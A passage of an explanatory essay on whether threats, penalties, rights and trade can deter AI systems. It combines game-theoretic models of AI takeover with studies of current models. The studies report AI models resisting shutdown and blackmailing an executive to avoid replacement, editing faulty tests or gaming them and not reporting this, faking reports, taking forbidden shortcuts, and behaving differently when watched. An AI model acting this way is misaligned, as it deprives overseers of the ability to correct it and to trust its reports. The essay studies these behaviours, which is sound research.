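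The engineering half is much harder. Hernandez Delgado points out that nobody has a reliable way to make an advanced system obey the law, and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently when unobserved. Experiments on current models give some grounds for this worry. Suppose nine agents in ten really follow the law, and the tenth does so only when observed. If all ten pass the test, a buyer can't learn from an agent's certificate which kind it is.

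Another objection is that an agent could follow a law's wording while defeating its purpose. Under a ban on counterfeits, for example, it might change one line of the logo and carry on selling. To follow the purpose, it has to work out what the ban is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the problem of teaching machines human values, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. This seems too strong, because a lawyer can predict how a court will read a statute without sharing the judges' values. An AI agent might learn to do the same, though it would also have to act on its prediction when nobody is checking.

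The critique's remedies include better tests, training that makes lawfulness part of how a model describes itself, and continued monitoring with the power to restrict a model that misbehaves. Monitoring and restriction would be useful even if the other remedies failed, because they do not depend on what the model wants.

### A paperclip maker that needs zinc

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about penalties. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a system far more intelligent than people that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it. Thompson uses letters for the results, but these numbers fit his conditions:

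| What happens | Result for the AI system | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the zinc | 5 | 10 |
| It steals, and humans do nothing | 10 | −30 |
| It steals, and humans take the zinc back and punish it | −20 | −10 |

Thompson works backwards from the last decision. After a theft, humans lose 10 by punishing it and 30 by doing nothing, so they punish it. The system foresees this and buys the zinc instead of stealing it. If humans lost 50 by punishing a theft, they would do nothing, and the system would steal. The threat is credible only if humans lose less by punishing a theft than by doing nothing.

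That condition becomes harder to meet as people depend more on a system. If the paperclip maker also runs the railways, switching it off may do more damage than the theft did. But Thompson's humans consider only this one theft. If other AI systems are watching, it may be worth losing 50 instead of 30, because the extra 20 is less than the harm from even one more theft. The governor had the same reason to arrest preachers even when doing so left him worse off.

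Thompson assumes that the penalty is harsh enough to deter. His penalties include fines and limits on electricity, which reduce the number of paperclips the system can make, so they could matter even to a system that values making paperclips above everything else. Humans also take back the zinc, so the system gains nothing from a theft that is certain to be punished, and even a light penalty would be enough to deter it.

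Deterrence becomes difficult when the system might escape punishment. With the numbers in the table, it steals if it thinks the chance of punishment is below one in six. If it could seize every mine and factory on earth, which would be worth 10,000 to it, it would try unless it thought the chance of punishment was at least 99.75 per cent. Humans cannot offset this by raising the penalty indefinitely, because the worst they can do to its goal may be to destroy the system and all its paperclips. Penalties therefore prevent petty theft much more easily than a takeover, unless peaceful trade is also worth a great deal to the system.

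Sanctions do not work against a goal that an AI system can achieve with a single act. If its only goal is to publish a secret document, it has nothing left to lose once the document is out, so humans would have to keep the document away from it.

### When humans are too weak to punish

The system in this game is weaker than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because humans can still overpower it. Thompson accepts that penalties fail against a system much stronger than any government. He argues that such a system might still leave people something, because it would benefit from what they produce later. If several such systems rule different places, people can move to the place where the system takes the least. If there is only one, it may tax people rather than rob them.

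Suppose it could take everything, which would bring it 100 this year but only 10 in each later year, because people would have little means or reason to produce more. Taxing them would bring 40 every year. It chooses taxes if

*δ* × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

where *δ* is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. It therefore taxes people if next year's income is worth at least two-thirds as much to it as this year's. Thompson expects such a system to be patient, because its backups give it a very long future.

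Thompson argues that even a system with only one chance to take anything may have to bargain. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and refuse to produce more until the system paid them in advance.

All this assumes that people are worth more to the system than whatever could replace them. If machines on the same land would bring it 60 a year, it would not settle for 40 from people. Thompson replies that the system may have better uses for its own processing power than mining zinc, but people also occupy land and use energy that the system may want for itself. The outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe can also be grim. He compares one possible ruler to a "rational slave-owner" who keeps his slaves healthy because they produce more.

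The system may also be less patient than Thompson thinks. Backups protect it from accidents but not from being replaced by a rival. If it thinks it has an even chance of losing control each year, it should value next year's income at no more than half of this year's, and it will take everything now. For the same reason, Thompson warns against deliberately building short-sighted AI systems. Other researchers have suggested building such systems because they may be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Their advice makes more sense for systems that people can still switch off, and Thompson's makes more sense for the rest.

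### If shutdown is coming anyway

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the threat of shutdown fails for the simpler reason that a system may be replaced even if it has done nothing wrong. They consider moderately powerful AI systems, which might win a fight with humans but might also lose it. Under current law, the company that builds such a system owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. A company would rather run a system whose goals overlap 80 per cent with its own than one whose goals overlap 40 per cent, so it has a strong incentive to replace the second.

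Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game between "AIs" and "humans", each treated as a single player. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by AIs is an attempt to disempower humans permanently. The first number in each cell is the result for AIs and the second is the result for humans:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
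|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI system in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib and Goldstein admit that relations between humans and AI systems might have a different structure, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

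Passing a law against attacks does not help deter an AI system. The system already expects humans to shut it down if they can, so threatening to shut it down for attacking gives it no additional reason not to attack.

This argument is weaker if the system is less sure that it will be shut down anyway. Suppose the prime-finder thinks its owners will delete it with probability 0.6 if it behaves and 0.95 if it attacks. The threat then deters it about a third as much as it would if good behavior guaranteed survival. Owners can also sometimes make an AI system worse off than it already expects to be, although Salib and Goldstein say they cannot. If the prime-finder expects its list of primes to outlast it, for example, its owners could threaten to erase the list.

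### Why a promise not to delete is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that protects them from the worst treatment but still lets humans make them work almost entirely for human purposes:

| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

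Humans still prefer to exploit the system, but it now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans are safe only while they exploit it, because if they became kinder and left it alone, it would do better to attack.

The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To maintain peace, humans must leave the system with more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, but there is only 3,999 to divide.

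The system may not believe humans' promise either. Everything humans give it under this law comes out of their own share, so they are always tempted to take it back. The temptation grows if they expect the system to become stronger, because they may decide to attack while they can still win. If the system expects them to break the promise eventually, it faces the same incentives as in the first game.

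### Trade instead of threats

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because an attack by either side might leave no courts in which the other could sue. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another such trade.

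Without a court, each side is tempted to cheat. Taking the vaccine without paying is worth 5 to the buyer, while an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. If courts make cheating worth only 2, both sides do better to keep the bargain. Three is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends all trade, whereas bargains can continue. After 1,667 of them, each side has earned 5,001:

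| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If each bargain is worth less than the one before, trade may never become the better option, however many bargains are made. Salib and Goldstein ignore this decline in value, and say that allowing for it would generally just mean more bargains before trade becomes the better option. If each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less to the system than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the decline has to be below 0.06 per cent. If the two sides make one bargain a day, and the decline comes entirely from the risk that trade will end, that risk has to be below about 20 per cent a year. A system that expects its owners to replace it within a year or two would not meet this condition, though larger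 or more frequent bargains would make it easier to meet.

Trade also has to be worth much more than 5,000 if the two sides distrust each other, because each wants to trade if the other will trade but to attack if the other will attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to the system. It will attack if it thinks the chance that humans are about to attack is above 1 in 11. If trade is worth 20,000, it will keep trading until it thinks that chance is above 15 in 16. Salib and Goldstein recognize this problem and think granting rights early could help solve it. If humans share the gains from trade with a system they could easily dominate, they give it some evidence that they mean to keep trading.

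They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. It is hard to know how far this applies to AI systems, since the Israelis may have changed their minds about Palestinians as well as about their own financial interests.

If AI systems did own property, threats could work again. A court could fine a system in proportion to its offence or bar it from certain markets, as it can strike off a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to stop systems from improving themselves without human oversight or buying weapons and political influence. They would base each penalty on how much the offence helped the system become ungovernable, because the immediate harm might be zero. They would also deny systems any right to copy themselves,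 because enough cooperating copies could make attacking more attractive than trading.

### When trade stops working

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans may still have something to sell even if AI systems are better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may be able to do her taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that is trying to find primes and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can keep all its chips working on primes.

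This depends on which resource the system is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. If the prime-finder is short of energy, every person it keeps alive uses some of the energy it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power stations.

A very powerful system might also keep the peace only on terms that are terrible for humans. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If the system instead has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 5 per cent, it can expect about 90 per cent from fighting, and humans would have to give up at least that much to keep the peace. The gains from future trade might make it accept less, but only if it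 still needs what humans sell.

Rights could speed up this change, since a system that is free to earn money can spend it on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst postpone the war. But they accept that humans might have no chance of winning a later war. They also say that cooperation depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end. If a system can foresee when it will no longer need humans, it knows roughly when trading will end, and humans who can foresee this too have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein suggest better defences, perhaps including a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an attack would still hurt the attacker.

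Trade cannot satisfy every goal. People can sell the prime-finder the computing time it wants, but a system that wants humans to have no power to make decisions wants something they will not sell at any price. It might trade peacefully for years, but only to gather the means to take that power from them. Trager and Zagorcheva thought a state could not deter highly motivated groups whose aims were exactly opposed to its own, and trade does not seem to solve that problem.

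### What developers have promised

Developers can give AI systems some assurance without waiting for new laws. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company existed. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some of its Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

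How much this promise helps depends on what the model wants, because a stored model is not running. A model that wants to go on existing may count storage as a much smaller loss than deletion. Suppose it counts deletion as a loss of 100 and storage as a loss of 10, and thinks it has a 0.2 chance of preventing either by copying itself to another computer. The attempt is worth 20 to it if it faces deletion but only 2 if it faces storage, so with the promise in place, even a small risk of punishment may be enough to deter it. The prime-finder gets much less from the promise, because it cannot search for primes while stored. To reassure it, the company would have to promise to run it again or to let another system continue the search.

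A promise to store every model, however it behaves, gives models less reason to resist retirement but also makes retirement a weaker punishment. A company could instead promise to store only models that behaved well, though this might not reassure a model that expected to be falsely accused.

Nor can a model sue the company for breaking a promise. Hernandez Delgado describes a proposal, drafted by the law professor Gabriel Weil, to make such promises more binding without giving AI systems rights. Trusted people would make enforceable contracts on a system's behalf, and could go to court to collect its reward if it did what it had agreed to do. They would also promise to pass the reward on in whatever form the system had asked for. No court would enforce that promise, so the system would still have to trust somebody, but it could choose people who gained nothing by switching it off.

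## How current AI models respond to threats

These proposals assume that changing what an AI system can expect to gain or lose will change how it behaves. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, which are trained on huge amounts of human writing and can act as agents by running programs and sending messages. Most tests involve shutdown or replacement, and hardly any threaten a model with a penalty for breaking a rule.

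### Models facing replacement

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper about halting AI agents, summarises some of the most alarming results. In an Anthropic study from 2025, leading models worked in a simulated company and learned that an executive was about to decommission them. They blackmailed him in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In another study, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted.

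Neither threat was a penalty for misconduct. The models in the simulated company faced replacement even if they behaved perfectly, like the fugitive who expects the police to shoot him whether or not he surrenders. If the financial agents expected dismissal for honestly reporting poor results, the threat gave them a reason to lie.

Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on newer models from six developers in summer 2026. It was looking for serious misconduct, so its findings are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

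### Why some models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. Some models did so in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown.

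Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concludes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that the model resisted shutdown to complete what it took to be its main goal, although the behavior looks like self-preservation. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it. In later tests, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown came before "literally any other instruction", and some still resisted, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Palisade adds that models will often face conflicting instructions in real use. TRT World reports that models resisted more often when they learned that they would never run again. A model that valued its own survival would behave this way, but so might one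 imitating the many stories in which machines refuse to be switched off.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. It also argues that most results for twelve of the thirteen models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

A threat of later deletion could deter a model that values its own survival but not one that only wants to finish its task. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive, a behavior that fear of their own deletion would not explain.

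### A simulated famine

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested models in a simulated world where agents die if they run out of energy. Agents can share energy or kill one another for it. In one test, two agents had very little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in half. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Haiku usually shared its energy.

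Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the models they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed the same. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have had only six trials, in which case GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

In another test, the models were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, but always did when the path was safe.

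Masumori and Ikegami think models pick up survival instincts from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. On that view, the models that crossed the poison put their task above survival, as a committed agent would. But they may instead have treated death as an ordinary move in a game. Since the poison was a hazard rather than a threat, the test does not show whether they would have obeyed someone who offered to spare them.

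### Coding tasks with a faulty test

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) studied more recent models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one program had to recognise phrases that read the same backwards, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. The faulty test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama", which is such a phrase.

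Models were told to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that gave the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

Five models did each task six times, making 600 episodes. Ozer and Nti varied the pressure (none, repeated failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown) and whether a notice said that a human auditor would review every file change. They later ran two more models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in the same way:

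| Model | Cheated overall | Without notice | With notice | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 69% | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

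The shutdown threat pressured the models to succeed rather than penalizing them for cheating. For example, if a model would lose 100 units of value by being shut down, and thinks the chance of shutdown is 0.8 if it leaves a test failing and 0.2 if it cheats, then cheating reduces its expected loss from 80 to 20. So if the models wanted to avoid shutdown and believed the threat, we would expect them to cheat more.

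Among the three original models that cheated, the cheating rate was 68 per cent with no pressure and 67 per cent with the shutdown threat. Repeated failure and criticism raised it to 86 per cent. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may take an explicit threat of replacement as a sign that they are being tested, while criticism seems like part of ordinary work. Alternatively, the models may not have minded being shut down. These comparisons were exploratory, and with 120 episodes at each level of pressure, they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

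Ozer and Nti's preregistered test of pressure combined criticism with the shutdown threat. Cheating rose under pressure and fell with the auditor's notice, but neither effect was statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses (adjusted *p* = 0.093 for both).

### What the auditor's notice changed

The notice seems to have worked on GPT-5.6 and, more strongly, on Kimi, though these comparisons were exploratory too. Nagin's finding that certainty deters more than severity might suggest that the notice would work on every model. The notice did not mention a penalty, so a model had to guess what would happen if the auditor disapproved.

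DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with the notice as without it. But the share of cheating episodes in which their reasoning considered detection rose with the notice, from 18 to 53 per cent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 per cent for Qwen. In one of these episodes, Qwen edited the faulty test and prepared an excuse in case of review, reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

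A model that expects scrutiny may also try to hide what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation that found at least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in tampering with records of their actions. Models in the coding study could not alter their logs, so nobody knows whether the notice would have led them to try.

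### One sentence that ended the cheating

Ozer and Nti also ran 280 episodes with all seven models after adding a sentence to the instructions. The sentence gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, and told the model to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict. No model cheated, whether or not it was criticised for past failures. In the matching original episodes, the five models that cheated had done so 88 per cent of the time.

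"Cheating" is a rather harsh word for some of what happened, because the original instructions demanded two incompatible things and most models chose to pass the tests. Google DeepMind had found much the same with shutdown, where Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when told which instruction took priority. But ambiguity doesn't excuse a model for hiding its choice from the user. The models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 per cent of cheating episodes, but only 30 per cent of their reports explained it clearly.

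The new instructions also included an assurance that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, so the model would not fail for being honest. Ozer and Nti's experiment cannot separate the effect of this assurance from the effect of the rule. Giving some models the rule without the assurance could separate the two effects.

### What models say about cheating

Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti asked all seven models what they would do in workplace dilemmas, such as whether to skip a failing test so that a report looked clean. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When told to imagine having human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times.

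Neither GPT-5.6 nor Kimi ever chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of the coding episodes and Kimi in 69 per cent. The tasks may explain part of the gap, because a dilemma that labels one option as the shortcut is easier to recognise than a contradiction hidden in a set of tests. But a developer who relied on interviews would have expected both models to behave much better than they did.

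The models' answers about threats were also misleading. With imagined human impulses, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25 per cent of dilemmas without pressure and 65 per cent under a threat of shutdown, but in the coding tasks the shutdown threat made no visible difference to the three models that cheated.

The models' reasons for refusing were also a poor guide to which models would be deterred by the risk of being caught. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals in the human-impulse dilemmas and never mainly cited the risk of being caught or punished. DeepSeek mainly cited that risk 17 times and Qwen 36 times. Yet of the three, only GPT-5.6 cheated less when it expected an auditor.

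### Opportunities matter more than stakes

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven kinds of office and computing work. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden, such as taking another team's budget without approval. Models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for about two-thirds of the cases.

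Telling models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut, and adding existential stakes lowered the rate by half a percentage point. When the official procedure could not work, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. In runs where the shortcut was allowed, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points.

Models were less likely to take a shortcut that achieved nothing, which is some support for deterrence by denial. Giving them an honest way to finish may also help. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs where the procedure was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck.

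### Punishment in a game

One experiment did allow a penalty to follow the act. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four model agents play a game economists often run with human players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so each token contributed benefits the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

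In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can pay one token to take three from any of them. A player who contributes nothing keeps 12 more tokens than one who contributes all 20, so if others spend five tokens punishing that player, the 15-token loss makes contributing nothing less profitable. Among people, the option of punishing raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among Teo's agents, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

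One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. Three of the six model sizes tended to punish those who gave more, so giving more did not make a player safer. But the largest model tended to punish those who gave less, and its contributions did not rise either.

The agents may also have had no more reason to mind fines than the hermit who does not care about money, because the neutral version of the game used for this comparison never told them to earn as many tokens as possible. All the models came from the older Qwen 2.5 family, and Teo's software sometimes recorded an unreadable punishment decision as zero. The study, a working draft, is weak evidence about what newer models would do if they wanted the tokens.

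### Harmless targets for threats

Threats can also target the person an AI agent works for. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, both Alice and Bob lose. Bob could instead give the agent a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it tries to protect as much as his real interests. If the agent tries as hard to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does to prevent the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

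The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gives in to threatened advertisements 40 per cent of the time but to threatened money-burning only 10 per cent of the time, Alice will go back to the advertisements. She also has to believe that the agent has the goal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) used 101 imagined scenarios to test four ways of getting a model to respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats. Simply telling the model to adopt this surrogate goal worked poorly. Extra training on examples worked much better. So did asking the model to spot a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and answer that threat in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth method added training for the translation step. The two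 translation methods had the fewest side effects, such as the model trying to stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat.

In early trials, models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models sometimes gave in to these as often as to real threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the writing used to train models contains few pointless threats, because people who threaten something odd usually know that their target would dislike it. Other models seemed never to give in to anything. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions to get varied responses to real threats and fewer concessions to pointless ones, so the final results are weak evidence of how models respond to threats by default. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also old by 2026.

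### A penalty for the forbidden act

If a model gives in to a threat about pizzas as well as to a serious threat, its response to the serious one is poor evidence that it weighed the harm. It may have recognised the form of a threat and continued the story in the usual way.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Telling the models they were under pressure multiplied their measured impatience by 2.8 in a new conversation, but by 12.6 when the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers. The models probably took the repeated question as a hint that they should answer differently. *Incomplete Tasks* found that whether models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown depended partly on where it was placed.

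Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it violated policy, "I'd fail an alignment test". If that was why it held back, it might behave differently in real use.

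To test deterrence, researchers would have to threaten a model with a penalty for the forbidden act itself, and the model would have to believe the threat. They would also need a rule that models sometimes break even when it is clear, because models in Ozer and Nti's tasks did not cheat when the rule was clear. The budget task in which the official procedure is blocked might work.

Suppose an agent has to finish as many jobs as possible in one long session. After some ordinary jobs, it reaches several that it can finish only by taking a forbidden shortcut. If a random check catches it, it loses that job and two it had already finished. An agent that cared only about finished jobs would take the shortcut when the chance of a check was below one in three, but not when it was higher. The checks and losses would have to happen during the session, so the agent could see that the threat was real.

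A second group would lose finished jobs as often as the first, whatever they did. A third would receive only a reminder of the rule, since reminders alone seem to have a large effect. If shortcuts became rarer in the first group than in the other two, and most of the drop came once the chance of a check passed one in three, that would be good evidence that the penalty deterred the agent.

Researchers could then threaten the agent with shutdown for the rest of the session instead of lost jobs. An agent that minds shutdown only because it interrupts its work would have a lot to lose at the start and nothing on the last job. If the threat deterred it early but not at the end, it would probably value its work rather than its survival.
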